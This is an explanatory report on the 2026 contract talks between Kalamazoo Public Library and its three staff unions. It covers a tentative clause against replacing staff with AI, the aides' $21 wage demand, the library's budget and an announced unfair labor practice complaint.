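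Translation software can put a flyer into Spanish or help at the desk. It could also help with tours like those Kalamazoo staff gave in May to three adult-education classes, in which most students were learning English. The software would mostly add to what staff can do, although it could weaken the case for hiring someone bilingual. Publicity work is more exposed to automation. The library's marketing department sent eight emails in May, totaling 269,052 copies, and a language model could have drafted any of them. It is unclear which of the department's staff, if any, belong to a union.

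The director's June report to the trustees shows how much other library work happens in person. None of its 32 numbered items is about AI. Staff had taken passport applications from 18 people at a drop-in fair and delivered more than 400 bags to preschoolers who could not attend a literacy event. The library assistant's post that the trustees upgraded in May had grown partly because it now included processing the Library of Things, a collection of objects that patrons can borrow. Current AI does little of this work, so the aides and custodians are less directly exposed to it than the librarians.

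AI can also enter the library without a decision by the trustees. American Libraries' *Exercising Agency with AI* (2026) reported that vendors are increasingly building AI into their products, according to Marshall Breeding, the editor of Library Technology Guides, who spoke to a conference panel in June. Breeding called its spread "inevitable" but said libraries had to "push back" to keep it optional. A catalog upgrade could automate part of a library assistant's job even if nobody at the library chose to buy AI.

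Some of the new work involves warning patrons about AI. Librarians at the New York Public Library, for example, have taught patrons about the risks of letting AI write a résumé unchecked. Brandy McNeil, a deputy director there, told the same panel that a library needs AI guidelines whether or not it adopts the technology.

### What other libraries' policies cover

Information Today's *A Comparative Analysis of Public Library Generative AI Policies* (2026), published in the November/December issue of the magazine *Computers in Libraries*, compares the policies of 16 public library systems. It found that the prevailing attitude was "responsible innovation", though libraries varied widely in how much risk they would tolerate. Because it examines only policy documents, it can show what libraries have told their staff to do but not whether the staff do it. The sample is also small, since the United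 States has about 9,000 public library systems, many of which may have no AI policy at all.

Research on these policies has just begun. *Accountability, Integrity*, a preprint based on a scan of American and Canadian library websites, reports no known earlier published analysis.

Library AI policies vary. St. Louis Public Library's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* aims to improve efficiency and "spur innovation", and has the technology department keep a list of tools that staff may use. It leaves patrons' use of AI to other policies. In its *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2025), Westmont Library in Illinois asks employees to limit their use of AI because of its environmental impact and "limited creative abilities". Seattle Public Library's *Library Use of Artificial Intelligence* sets standards for both acquiring and using AI, so it could cover the vendor products that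 worry Breeding.

The Baldwin Public Library in Birmingham, Michigan, adopted an AI policy on April 20, four weeks before the Kalamazoo trustees took theirs off the agenda. Baldwin Public Library's *Artificial Intelligence Tools Policy* (2026) covers staff operations and technology that patrons use, and commits the library to equitable access, transparency and patron privacy. A Kalamazoo policy might well look similar, but this is a guess based on one other Michigan library.

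Middletown Public Library in Rhode Island has a rule that comes closer to the question of jobs. Under its *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, AI may assist staff but does not replace human oversight or professional responsibility, and its use "shall not diminish patrons' ability to seek assistance directly from library staff". This protects a service to patrons, so it would probably stop the library from replacing the whole reference desk with a chatbot, but the library could employ fewer people there as long as patrons could still get help from a staff member.

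The American Library Association (ALA) released national guidance about a month after the May meeting. ALA designed it to help institutions write AI policies with professional values in mind, according to American Libraries' *How ALA’s AI Guidance Came Together* (2026). ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026) treats labor as one of those values, along with others such as privacy and intellectual freedom. It also lists labor among the risks that can justify delaying, refusing or removing a product, and calls such a decision "an affirmative professional choice". The guidance isn't binding by itself, but a contract can give it some force. In May, while ALA was still drafting the guidance, the Tompkins County library and its support staff agreed to refer to it in their contract.

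### A policy and a contract

If the Kalamazoo trustees adopted a policy stating that AI would never replace staff, a majority of the seven could normally repeal it at a later meeting, and three of their terms end in December 2026. Library policies often say that they may change. Westmont's does, and the sample wording in the American Library Association's *Library AI Policy* has the library review its policy periodically to keep it in line with new technology, the law and "the library's operational objectives". If those objectives came to include a smaller payroll, the trustees could revise the policy to match.

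The library could not change a contract term on its own until the contract expired. Stacy Nowicki, who is on the librarians' bargaining team, told WMUK that "we're locked in for three years". She was explaining why the librarians were pressing hard on pay, but a fixed term normally applies to the whole contract. If a new kind of AI exposed a gap in the wording a year later, the unions would also need the library's consent to fix it early.

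The two documents also tend to bind different people. A library's AI policy consists mostly of instructions to employees, such as Kenosha's rule on disclosing AI answers, and the library can usually discipline someone who ignores them. A no-replacement clause restricts the employer, and the union could file a grievance if the library broke it. An employee who thought the library had broken its own policy might have no remedy beyond complaining to management or speaking for three minutes during public comment at a trustees' meeting.

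The library generally has to bargain before making a policy change that affects a mandatory subject of bargaining, such as adding discipline for undisclosed use of AI, unless the contract already gives it the right to act. A policy also has some advantages over a contract. It can cover patrons, managers and staff outside the unions, and the trustees can correct a mistake within a month or two. Patron privacy and the accuracy of AI answers suit a policy, while a promise about jobs is worth more to the staff in a contract. The library can have both, and for union members the contract would ordinarily prevail where they conflict.

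## August 2026: the tentative agreement on AI

Nearly all public information about the AI term comes from WMUK's August 5, 2026 story. The station quoted Qynce Chumley, treasurer of the aides' union, on why the aides wanted the term, but not on what it contains. The statement that the library cannot replace members of any of its unions with AI is in the reporter's words.

The public has a journalist's paraphrase of a union officer's description of the agreement, and either person could have left out a qualifier. This happened with the Tompkins County library contract in New York. A local news story, *Tompkins Library workers secure contract after lengthy talks*, mentioned "protections related to artificial intelligence", employee input on the library's AI audits and access to training. It did not mention that the library had promised only that AI would not "unduly" affect jobs and pay. The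 Kalamazoo agreement may contain a similar qualifier.

The library has neither confirmed nor denied Chumley's account. Its administration declined an interview and would not discuss specifics, but told WMUK it was "committed to negotiating in good faith". Two weeks later, when WMUK asked about pay, the library's negotiating team replied that "it isn't appropriate to share what's happening in negotiations publicly". The library seems to avoid discussing any bargaining subject publicly, so its silence about AI is poor evidence for or against the account.

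Chumley is the only union official WMUK cited on the AI term. Stacy Nowicki of the librarians' union also spoke to the station for the story, but her reported remarks are about pay and parental leave. WMUK did not say whether Chumley took part in the negotiations.

Even so, the negotiators probably agreed on something about AI. Chumley made a specific claim on the record that the employer could have contradicted, and union members would normally see the text before voting on it. It is less certain that the term is a flat ban, because a union officer has good reason to simplify when describing a success.

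### One agreement or three

WMUK's headline refers to "an agreement" reached by the "unions", which suggests a single joint text. But Chumley's account would also fit three separate drafts with matching AI articles, or a deal that only the aides' union had reached so far.

The difference affects who could enforce the ban. A union can normally file a grievance only under its own contract. If each of the three contracts contained the ban, the librarians' union could act when a librarian lost a job to AI, but the aides' union could not, even though its members wanted the protection. Under a joint contract, or an aides' contract that also named the other unions' members, the aides' union might be able to file the grievance, though the library would probably object that the union doesn't represent the librarian.

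Neither side appears to have published the text or a summary of it. Some libraries and unions publish such documents. University of Washington's *2026 SEIU 925-Libraries CBA Tentative Agreement* (2026) contains the articles that the university and its library staff's union had accepted so far. Article 1 ends with "Tentatively Agreed To" and electronic signatures from both sides, dated February 12 and 13. The article on discrimination follows as a separate document. If the Kalamazoo negotiators worked the same way, a signed AI article exists and may be no longer than a page. Michigan's Freedom of Information Act covers public libraries, so a resident could request the article, although the library might try to withhold it while talks continued.

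Negotiations were still open on October 1, as Symonds reported, so the AI term was almost certainly not yet enforceable then.

### Why the aides bargained over other people's jobs

Chumley gave WMUK two reasons for wanting the term. The first is that librarians and library assistants supervise the aides, and "we don't want to be being supervised by AI". The second is that many aides hope to become librarians, so "we want to protect our future jobs".

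The second reason is long-term self-interest. Librarian jobs usually require a master's degree, so an aide who wants one may spend several years and a lot of money before applying. If AI reduces the number of librarian jobs in the meantime, the aide bears the loss. Unions sometimes protect their current members at the expense of people hired later, for example by accepting a lower pay scale for new staff. The aides' union has less reason to do that with librarians' jobs, because some of its members hope to be the new hires.

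There may also be a practical reason that Chumley did not mention. If the library had a chatbot and fewer librarians, patrons who got a bad answer would take the problem to whoever was at the desk, often an aide.

Chumley's first reason combines two fears that call for different contract terms. One is that AI will replace the supervisors, and the other is that software will manage the aides. Either could happen without the other. The library could keep every librarian and still let a program assign shifts, count the books each aide shelves and draft the performance reviews. It could also replace half its librarians with AI and have the rest supervise the aides in person.

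Chumley also said the aides did not want "those processes" managed by AI. WMUK did not specify the processes, but scheduling and performance reviews would be the obvious ones. A no-replacement clause would cover them only if software took over so much of a supervisor's work that the supervisor lost the job. The tentative agreement addresses performance reviews, so it may require a human reviewer, but WMUK reported no such rule.

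### How a no-replacement clause would apply

The five cases here are hypothetical. The Kalamazoo wording is not public, so the cases test language from other contracts. The conclusions are analysis and do not report what the library has agreed to do. Much of the language comes from the American Federation of Teachers' AI toolkit for its local unions, which lists recent contract terms (AFT, 2026).

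#### A layoff after a chatbot takes over reference questions

The Kalamazoo Public Library reports that staff at the central library logged 526 questions from patrons in May 2026, 401 in person and 125 by phone. That is about 17 a day, so several staff members probably share the work, and none does it full time.

Suppose that four librarians each spend a quarter of their time answering questions, and a chatbot takes over all of that work. The library then needs one fewer librarian and lays one off. If the clause says only that the library may not "replace" a member with AI, management could argue that the chatbot did not replace this librarian, because three colleagues now do most of the librarian's former work. The union would reply that the librarian would still have a job if the library had not bought the chatbot. Both descriptions would be accurate, and an arbitrator would have to decide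 which one fits the word "replace".

A 2026 memorandum at Eastern Illinois University avoids this problem. As AFT quotes it, the university may not eliminate union positions through layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI. An arbitrator could then decide whether a chatbot caused a layoff without finding that one machine replaced one person. But because of the word "direct", the library could still defend a layoff if it could point to a budget shortfall as the immediate cause.

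The phrase "in whole or in part" would be better for the union. An even better clause would presume that AI caused any layoff within a year of a new AI tool taking over some of the employee's tasks, unless the library proves otherwise. The library has the budget memos and purchase records, so it can more easily prove the cause.

#### A librarian's post left unfilled

In June the library lowered its 2025–26 budget for librarians' salaries by $127,183, or about 7 percent, and gave vacant librarian posts as a main reason. It expected to fill all its vacant positions early in the next fiscal year. Its budget documents don't connect the vacancies with AI.

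If the library left a post open because AI tools allowed the remaining librarians to cope, a clause that protects "members" would probably not apply, since an empty post has no member. The Eastern Illinois wording would not help either, because its ban on eliminating positions covers only layoffs. A New York bill from the 2023–24 session, also in the AFT toolkit, is similarly limited, since it would stop automated decision systems from altering the rights and benefits of the state's "existing employees". To cover the vacancy, the Kalamazoo clause would have to mention vacant positions, as the contract at The New Republic does.

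This case matters most for Chumley's second reason. An aide can become a librarian at Kalamazoo only when the library has a librarian position to fill. A ban that protected only current librarians would do little for the "future jobs" the aides wanted to protect.

A contract can also reserve certain work for people. At the City University of New York, the instructor of record for every course must hold an instructional staff title. A library contract might require a librarian to be on duty at the central reference desk whenever the building is open. The union could prove a violation from the staff schedule alone, without showing why the desk was empty. But the library would have to pay for a librarian on quiet evenings when an aide and a phone number might be enough.

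#### Shorter hours with no dismissals

In the same June revision, the library cut the year's budget for aides by $32,077 and for interns by $52,647, saying it had reduced their hours "to reflect library activity and service area staffing". At the aides' rate of $15.30, the cut for aides equals about 2,100 hours, or roughly what one full-time employee works in a year.

There is no sign that AI contributed to the cut in hours. But if AI tools let more patrons get what they needed without visiting the desk, the library could cut hours again and truthfully give the same explanation. A ban on replacing workers would be poorly suited to preventing such cuts, because an aide who loses a few hours a week still has a job.

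The Eastern Illinois memorandum does address this kind of loss. It adds that an employee's "appointment level" (the share of a full-time job the person holds) should not fall as a direct result of generative AI. This wording is slightly weaker than the ban on layoffs, which uses "shall" rather than "should", and an employer might argue that the difference was deliberate.

A guaranteed minimum number of hours a week might protect the aides better than any AI clause. It would apply whether the library blamed software, falling attendance or a tight budget, and the union would need only the payroll records to prove a violation. The library would also give up more, since it could no longer freely cut hours for reasons unrelated to AI.

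#### A supplier that catalogs with AI

The library's budget for cataloging and processing rises by only $1,050 in 2026–27, which does not suggest a large shift of work to outside suppliers. But suppose the library buys so many AI-written catalog records from a supplier that it needs one fewer library assistant.

If the clause restricted only the library's own use of AI, management could answer that it had used none and had only bought catalog records. The union would need wording such as "directly or through a contractor" to cover those purchases. It might do better with an ordinary subcontracting article, which would limit the library's right to send union members' work to outside suppliers, whether those suppliers used a language model or low-paid catalogers in another state.

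The union would also have to learn how the supplier produced the records. The Heartland Faculty Association, another union in the AFT toolkit, won a 2025 agreement that requires the college to disclose vendor contracts and the intended functions of AI tools if a committee asks. Disclosure would give the union evidence for a grievance, though it would not save the library assistant's job.

#### Software that schedules or scores the aides

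The head of human resources told the trustees in May that the library was still installing a new human resources information system (HRIS). Employers use such systems to keep personnel records, and some products also assign shifts or track performance. The minutes do not mention which functions the library bought or whether any of them use AI.

If software like this set the aides' shifts and scored their work, the librarians and library assistants could all keep their jobs. The library would be complying with a no-replacement clause, but the aides would still have what Chumley said they did not want. To prevent that, they would need a rule about who makes decisions, such as one requiring a human supervisor to approve each schedule and performance review, be able to explain it, and have the authority to change it.

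The "sole basis" rule in the Tompkins contract is a weaker version of this, and Stratton does not list scheduling among the decisions the rule covers. That is a serious omission for part-time workers, because their schedule determines how much they earn each week and whether they can hold a second job or attend classes.

### What the clause cost the library

The library arguably gave up very little. Its June budget added no salaried positions but planned to fill the vacant ones, so there was no sign that it wanted to replace anyone. Information Today found that public libraries with AI policies mostly favor "responsible innovation". Few of them would say publicly that they want fewer librarians. Employers also have a reason to concede inexpensive terms early, because they can then point to progress while they hold out on pay. It is unclear whether the unions gave anything in return.

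The library's budget allows a rough estimate of what a strong clause might cost. Librarians and library assistants, the two groups Chumley was most worried about, account for about $3.5 million of the $6.7 million budgeted for salaries in 2026–27. If AI allowed the library to cut a tenth of these jobs, it would save about $350,000 a year before benefits, or 2 percent of its revenue. A clause that blocked those cuts would cost the library that much only if it would otherwise have made them, and in August 2026 there was no public evidence that it would.

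The argument for the clause is that unions should bargain early, while a library asks for little in return for a promise to keep jobs. Once the library has bought an AI system and budgeted for the savings, it will ask for much more. A library's plans can also change quickly. The Cuyahoga County library in Ohio made AI a strategic priority for 2026, according to Signal Cleveland. A circulation supervisor there implied during public comment that the library had not asked employees for their views on its AI policy, although an executive said the library was talking with them.

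An early clause may also help the unions after the contract expires. A public employer in Michigan generally has to keep existing terms on mandatory subjects of bargaining in place while it negotiates a new contract. If a no-replacement clause counts as a mandatory subject, which is likely but unsettled, the library would have to bargain before dropping it, and the unions could ask for something in exchange.

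The case for bargaining early is stronger if the clause covers vacant posts. The clause could cost the library almost nothing in 2026 and still be valuable to the staff, just as insurance is cheap when the danger looks remote. But if it only forbids the library to dismiss current members, the library could eventually make most of that $350,000 saving by not replacing librarians and library assistants who retire or resign.

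## August and September 2026: the dispute over pay and benefits

By August 2026 the unions and the library had tentatively agreed on AI and working conditions, but not on pay and benefits, the most expensive subjects. The aides' union wanted a raise of more than a third, and the librarians' union wanted higher salaries and paid parental leave. The support staff union's demands are not public.

### The aides' demand for $21 an hour

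Library aides and custodians earn $15.30 an hour no matter how long they have worked at the library, Chumley told WMUK. The union wants $21, a 37 percent increase. Chumley said people were finding it harder every year to keep up with the cost of living in Kalamazoo.

The aides' rate was already $15.30 in October 2025. US consumer prices rose 4.2 percent in the year to May 2026, the fastest pace since 2023, according to the finance report the library gave its trustees in June. After a year of inflation at that rate, an aide would need about $15.94 an hour to buy what $15.30 bought before. Michigan's minimum wage is also due to rise from $13.73 to $15 on January 1, 2027, which would leave the aides 30 cents above it.

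Later in August the union's president, Jack Soderberg, told WMUK that the library had increased its latest pay offer by only 17 cents. He said the offer made members feel undervalued. If 17 cents was the whole raise, the aides' pay would rise 1.1 percent to $15.47 an hour, and someone working 25 hours a week would gain $221 a year before tax. If the library had added 17 cents to an earlier offer, the total raise would be larger, but neither side has disclosed it.

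The library's negotiators would not comment on how much they were offering. They said the two sides were meeting weekly and that "fair and competitive wages" were one of their goals. They did not name the employers they wanted to compete with.

It is also unclear whether the union wants $21 immediately or by the end of the contract, which will probably last three years. Three equal percentage raises would have to be about 11 percent each to reach $21.

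### Why a raise could cost an aide Medicaid

Chumley also said that the current wage leaves most of the aides' union "right on the cusp of being kicked off of Medicaid", the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and that some members had already lost it. In Michigan, Medicaid covers most adults under 65 with incomes up to 138 percent of the federal poverty level, which in 2026 is about $22,000 a year for someone living alone.

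At $15.30 an hour, a single aide with no other income reaches Medicaid's income limit by working between 27 and 28 hours a week all year. The library has advertised an aide position of 24 to 27 hours a week, which would pay between $19,094 and $21,481 a year and closely fits Chumley's description. Medicaid eligibility generally depends on current monthly income, so an aide at the upper end of that range could go over the limit by covering a colleague's shifts for a few weeks or taking a small second job.

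A raise to $21 an hour would put most single aides over the limit, which they would reach at about 20 hours a week. Someone working 24 hours would earn $26,208, or $7,114 more than before. The aide would have to pay for taxes and other health insurance out of that increase, probably a subsidized plan from the federal marketplace. Most aides would still have more money than before, but one with high medical bills could lose much of the gain.

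A smaller raise could leave some aides worse off. At $17 an hour, a single aide working 27 hours a week would earn $23,868 a year, which is $2,387 more than now but enough to end the aide's Medicaid coverage. If the sides settle on a rate between the current one and $21, the union may also need to ask for help with health insurance. WMUK did not report whether part-time staff can get insurance through the library.

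The Medicaid income limit depends on household size. For a parent with one child it is nearly $30,000, so an aide in that position could work 27 hours a week at $21 an hour, earn just under the limit, and keep Medicaid. If an aide is married, the spouse's income also counts.

### The librarians' pay and parental leave

Stacy Nowicki of the librarians' union told WMUK that the union wanted salaries closer to what other institutions pay their librarians. Nowicki called some of the library's initial offers "downright insulting". Neither side has published a figure, so neither the offers nor the demand can be compared with salaries elsewhere.

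The union also wants eight weeks of paid parental leave. Nowicki said the library provides none, so librarians who have a child use their personal leave or take leave under the Family and Medical Leave Act. This federal law gives eligible employees up to 12 weeks of job-protected leave but does not require employers to pay them.

Nowicki described a colleague who took this leave without pay and had to pay "their own full rate" for health insurance. The law requires employers to maintain health coverage during the leave on the same terms as before, so the colleague should have owed only the usual employee contribution. Nowicki may have meant that contribution, which the colleague had to cover without a paycheck. If the colleague also had to pay the library's share, either the library made a mistake or the law didn't protect part of the leave.

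Paid parental leave would probably cost the library much less than a general raise. For a librarian with a hypothetical salary of $60,000, eight weeks' pay is about $9,200. Even with three births in a year, leave pay would total less than $30,000, though the library might also have to pay substitutes.

Part-time staff may need paid leave more than full-time staff do. To qualify for unpaid federal leave, an employee must have worked at least 1,250 hours in the previous 12 months. An aide who worked 24 hours every week would have 1,248. If the library granted paid leave only to librarians, some aides would have no right to either kind of leave. WMUK attributed the demand to the librarians and did not mention whether the other two unions had made it.

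### The August 24 trustees' meeting

Before the trustees met on August 24, the aides' union asked residents to attend and support its demand. Soderberg told WMUK that a good turnout could push the library to make a better offer by showing that residents wanted "their tax dollars" to support library workers. It made sense to appeal to the trustees because they can authorize their negotiators to offer more. But the library's rules bar trustees and administrators from answering questions during public comment, so the union could not expect an immediate reply.

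It is unclear how many residents came, whether any of them spoke about pay, or how the trustees responded. The library had scheduled its next board meeting for September 28, at the Eastwood branch. Symonds reported that the talks were still going on as of October 1, so the appeal had not produced a settlement within five weeks, though the library may have improved its offer by then.

### Property tax revenue and salaries

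Chumley argued that the library could afford $21 because property values had been "soaring" for at least four years and its revenue had grown much faster than wages. Part of this claim can be checked against the budget that the library's administration proposed to the trustees on June 22, 2026. The figures below are in millions of dollars, for fiscal years ending June 30.

| | 2024–25 (audited) | 2025–26 (final estimate) | 2026–27 (proposed) | Change over two years |
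|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property tax and related revenue | 14.83 | 15.48 | 16.24 | +9.5% |
| Total revenue | 16.32 | 16.98 | 17.65 | +8.2% |
| Salaries | 6.52 | 6.68 | 6.68 | +2.5% |
| Benefits | 2.60 | 2.72 | 2.72 | +4.8% |
| Budget reserve | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | – |
| Transfer to capital projects | 1.58 | 2.00 | 1.80 | +13.9% |
| Fund balance at year end | 15.15 | 15.39 | 15.64 | +3.2% |

Chumley is right on these totals, because property tax and related revenue grows almost four times as fast as salaries. But the salary total is a poor measure of wage increases, because it also depends on how many people the library employs and for how many hours. The library lowered that total in June 2026, after posts stood vacant and hourly staff worked less than planned. Before that, it had budgeted $6.88 million for salaries in 2025–26, 5.5 percent more than in 2024–25.

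The 2026–27 figure is also provisional. Every salary line in the proposed budget, from administrators to substitutes, matches the final 2025–26 estimate to the dollar, so these lines include no raises. Because the library was negotiating with three unions and planned to fill its vacancies, actual salary spending will almost certainly be higher.

These figures also do not cover the four years that Chumley mentioned. Over a longer period, the aides' hourly rate has risen more than the recent freeze suggests, since $15.30 is about 20 percent more than the $12.74 that the library had offered for 2024/25 in the aides' first contract talks. A full test would require the aides' actual wages for each year and the library's revenue.

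Rising house prices also increase the library's tax revenue slowly. Michigan limits the yearly increase in a property's taxable value to inflation or 5 percent, whichever is lower. When the property is sold, its taxable value normally resets to half the market price, so the library gets much of the benefit of a housing boom only as homes are sold. In June it lowered its property tax forecast for 2025–26 by $81,788, partly because of fewer sales than expected and partly because of tax capture, in which a local authority keeps some of the tax from growth in property values to pay for development.

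The Headlee rollback has also limited the library's revenue by lowering its tax rate. The rate was 3.8999 mills in 2023, according to the library's *General Operations FY 23 24 Adjusted Budget* (2023), and 3.8565 in 2026. At the 2023 rate, the library would collect about $180,000 more in 2026–27. The decline is evidence that property values have outgrown inflation, as Chumley said, but it also means the library does not receive all of the growth.

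### The $717,278 reserve

The proposed budget includes a $717,278 line called "Budget Reserves", which accounts for more than four-fifths of the planned increase in operating expenditure. Neither the original nor the revised 2025–26 budget had such a reserve. In their notes to the trustees, Cockrell and Nnamdi Dike, the head of finance, described the new line only as "an allowance for budget reserves".

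The reserve may well be the money for the new contracts. The salary lines are frozen and the vacancies are due to be filled, so the money for the contracts would have to come from elsewhere. Keeping it separate also makes tactical sense, because if the library had budgeted for a 5 percent raise for librarians, their union could have read the figure in the public agenda and refused anything less. But the reserve could also be a general cushion against a fall in tax revenue or an expensive repair, and the administration has not publicly linked it to the negotiations.

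The library can reassign the money later. Under Kalamazoo Public Library's *KPL Budget Policy* (2022), the budget approved by June is preliminary, and the administration updates it during the fiscal year. A frozen salary line in June therefore does not prove that the library had decided against raises. If the library put the entire reserve into salaries, they would be 13.5 percent higher than in 2024–25 and would have grown faster than property tax revenue.

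### What $21 an hour would cost

The proposed budget has $714,700 for library aides. If everyone paid from that line earns $15.30 an hour, it covers about 46,700 hours of work a year, or roughly 35 people working 25 or 26 hours a week. Paying them $5.70 more an hour would cost about $266,000 a year, or about $287,000 with the employer's 7.65 percent payroll tax.

That is 1.6 percent of the library's revenue and less than 40 percent of the increase in property tax revenue it expects in 2026–27. The wage increase alone equals about $6 of the $386 that the owner of a house with a taxable value of $100,000 pays the library each year. By the same method, each additional dollar an hour for the aides would cost about $50,000 a year with payroll tax, while a 17-cent raise would cost less than $9,000.

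This calculation leaves out some costs. The budget has no separate line for custodians, so some or all of their pay may be in another category. Retirement contributions might also rise with wages, and the library might have to give other staff raises to preserve the pay differences between grades. Library assistants supervise aides, and $21 an hour is $43,680 a year for a full-time employee. If some assistants earn little more than that, their union would have a strong case for raising their pay too.

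The estimate also assumes the aides keep their hours. If the library raised the wage to $21 but kept the aides' budget at $714,700, it would have to cut their hours by 27 percent. An aide who now works 25 hours a week would work about 18 for the same weekly pay. The aide would gain free time or time for another job, but the library would lose around 12,700 hours of shelving, desk service and help with programs.

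### Paying for all three unions

The aides' demand looks affordable by itself. The library expects a surplus of $250,567 in 2026–27 even if it spends the whole reserve and makes its planned transfer to capital projects. The surplus would cover most of the $287,000, and a small part of the reserve would cover the rest.

The library would have less money for the aides' raise if it also gave raises to other staff. In June it cut its 2025–26 budget for salaries and benefits by $244,558. If it restored that spending in 2026–27 by filling vacancies and restoring hours, the reserve would fall to about $473,000. The aides' raise would reduce it to about $186,000. That would pay for a raise of less than 3 percent for everyone else, well below the 4.2 percent inflation rate. If the library also spent its expected surplus, the others could get between 6 and 7 percent. The librarians' salary demand is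 not public, so it is unknown whether that would satisfy them.

The administration's proposed budget also increases spending on digital materials by $125,241, or 16 percent. Cockrell told the trustees in May that libraries regularly pay up to six times the consumer price for an e-book, often with limits on how many times they can lend it. Spending on programming, which covers events and classes, rises by $68,050. Together, the two increases would pay for about two-thirds of the aides' raise, though patrons would notice cuts to either budget.

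### Savings and building projects

The library also has substantial savings. It expects a fund balance of $15.6 million in June 2027, almost as much as it plans to spend on operations that year. Its December 2023 budget documents listed balances between about $12 million and $13 million. The balance has grown even though the library moves well over $1 million a year into capital projects. In 2024–25 it moved $1.58 million and still had a surplus of $939,370, more than three times the annual cost of the aides' raise.

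About half of the expected balance, $7.8 million, is for cash flow. The library's fiscal year begins in July, but it does not levy its property tax until December, so it sets aside half of its annual operating budget to pay staff and suppliers in the meantime. Another $7.7 million is unassigned, meaning the library has not committed it to a particular purpose. Local governments are commonly advised to keep at least two months' spending in reserve, and the library's unassigned money alone would cover almost six.

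A large balance is still a weak basis for a permanent raise, because the library can spend its savings only once but has to pay the higher wage every year. The unassigned money could fund the aides' raise for more than 25 years at its current cost, but the library may need the money sooner for a recession, property tax refunds or a failed boiler. In 2025–26 the library increased its budget for these refunds from $15,000 to $90,000 because of one large claim.

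The yearly transfer to capital projects is more relevant because it comes from regular revenue. In June the administration recommended moving an additional $400,000 from the operating fund before the end of the 2025–26 fiscal year, which brought that year's transfer to $2 million. It proposed transferring $1.8 million in 2026–27. The additional $400,000 would have covered the aides' raise for more than a year.

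Much of the capital money is for the permanent Alma Powell branch on the northside. The library plans to have $3.5 million set aside for it by June 2027, up from $2.3 million a year earlier. Other projects include elevator repairs at the central building and a new roof at Eastwood. If the library postponed these projects to raise wages, it might face larger repair bills later, and northside residents could wait longer for a permanent building.

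The capital plan leaves more room for wages in later years. The transfer from the operating fund falls to $1.6 million in 2027–28 and $1.4 million in 2028–29. That last transfer would be $400,000 less than the one in 2026–27, a difference larger than the cost of the aides' raise. A union willing to phase in the $21 could cite that schedule, although a larger Alma Powell branch might need more staff by then.

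## October to December 2026: the unfair labor practice complaint and the state of the talks

The three unions announced on October 1, 2026 that they would file an unfair labor practice complaint against the library. They said the library should disclose how much it was paying a lawyer on its negotiating team, Symonds reported. In the complaint, the unions would presumably accuse the library of unlawfully withholding that figure, and they might make other accusations. The lawyer's fee is not directly related to AI, but the AI term is part of the same unfinished contract talks, so any delay to the contract would also delay the term.

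It is unclear whether the unions went on to file the complaint. Unions sometimes announce a complaint to put pressure on an employer, and an announcement is not evidence of what the employer did. In November 2025, the instructors' union at the Kalamazoo Regional Educational Service Agency, which serves local school districts, was in a similar dispute. The agency's superintendent told Symonds (2025) that neither announcing nor filing a complaint implied guilt.

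### What the library spends on lawyers

The library budgeted $90,000 for legal services in 2025–26 but had spent $18,578 by May 31, 2026, with a month of the fiscal year left. In June the administration recommended cutting the line to $40,000 to match expected use, and proposed the same amount for 2026–27, according to the Kalamazoo Public Library. The library probably would not have proposed that cut if it expected a long legal fight with its unions, although it can revise the budget during the year.

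Legal spending rose that spring, reaching $6,035 in May, almost a third of the eleven-month total and nearly five times the monthly average until then. Talks with the unions were under way, so the lawyer's work on them could explain the increase. But the accounting line for legal spending covers legal services of every kind, and the library might pay its negotiator from another line, such as the $91,400 it proposed for contracted services in 2026–27. These accounts are not enough to work out the lawyer's fee, and they stop four months before the unions' announcement.

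If legal bills continued at May's rate, the library would use up its $40,000 by about January 2027. That is a tiny share of its $17.7 million in revenue, but it would give the aides a raise of about 80 cents an hour for a year. In August their union's president complained to WMUK about a 17-cent increase in the library's offer. Comparing the legal bills to a raise is a little unfair to the library, because a raise is permanent, whereas the library needs some legal advice every year but would stop paying a negotiator once it had a contract. The comparison would still be effective at a trustees' meeting, which may be one reason the unions want the real figure.

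### When an employer must give a union information

The duty to bargain in good faith includes giving the other side the information it needs to bargain or to enforce a contract. Labor law presumes that information about the pay, hours and benefits of the employees a union represents is relevant, so the union does not have to explain why it is asking. If the aides' union asked how many hours each aide worked last year, the library would have to answer within a reasonable time.

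The lawyer's fee gets no such presumption, because the lawyer is not in any of the bargaining units and the fee is not a term of employment for anyone in them. The unions would therefore have to show that the figure would probably be useful for bargaining. That test is fairly generous, but wanting to embarrass the library in public would not meet it.

Their best argument may depend on what the library's negotiators have said in private. In *NLRB v. Truitt*, a 1956 case about a private employer, the US Supreme Court held that an employer that claims it cannot afford a raise may be bargaining in bad faith if it refuses to support the claim with evidence. Michigan's commission might well apply the same rule. If the library's negotiators said it could not afford to pay more, the unions could argue that they needed to see what it was spending on other things, including its lawyer. An employer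 that says only that it is unwilling to pay more does not have the same duty to provide evidence. The library has not said in its published statements about the talks that it cannot afford to pay more.

The library could reply that this argument has no obvious limit. If the unions may see the lawyer's bill because it comes out of the same budget as wages, they could also ask for the price of every database and roof repair. It could add that its monthly finance reports already disclose total legal spending, which is enough to judge what it can afford. It might also object that a lawyer's bills reveal strategy, for example by listing six hours spent preparing a final offer. That objection is strong against itemized bills, but the unions seem to want a single total, which would reveal much less.

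The unions could win such a case, but they would have a much easier one if the library had refused to provide wage records.

### What a public records request could obtain

The unions may be able to get the figure more simply through Michigan's Freedom of Information Act. It does not require people to explain why they want a public body's records, so the unions would not have to connect the fee with bargaining. They could ask for the lawyer's engagement letter, the invoices and the record of payments. The library would have five business days to respond and could extend that by ten more, so a decision should take about three weeks.

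The library could black out descriptions of legal advice, which attorney-client privilege protects, but hiding the amounts it paid would be harder to justify. It could charge for some of the staff time spent finding and redacting the records. If it refused the request, the unions could appeal to the trustees or sue in circuit court.

The Act covers only existing records. If the lawyer sends one monthly bill for all the library's legal work, the library would not have to calculate how much of it was for the negotiations. The unions might then get more through the duty to bargain, which can require an employer to compile information. It is unclear whether the unions tried a records request before announcing the complaint.

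### How the commission hears a complaint

A union, an employer or an individual employee can file an unfair labor practice complaint with the Michigan Employment Relations Commission. Labor lawyers call this first document a "charge", and it generally must be filed within six months of the conduct in question. If the library refused to disclose the fee in September 2026, for example, the unions would have until March 2027 to file.

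An administrative law judge usually holds a hearing, where the side that filed has to prove its case, and then writes a recommended decision. Either side may file objections, known as exceptions, and the commission then decides the case itself. If neither side objects, the recommendation normally becomes the commission's order. The losing side can appeal a commission decision to the state Court of Appeals.

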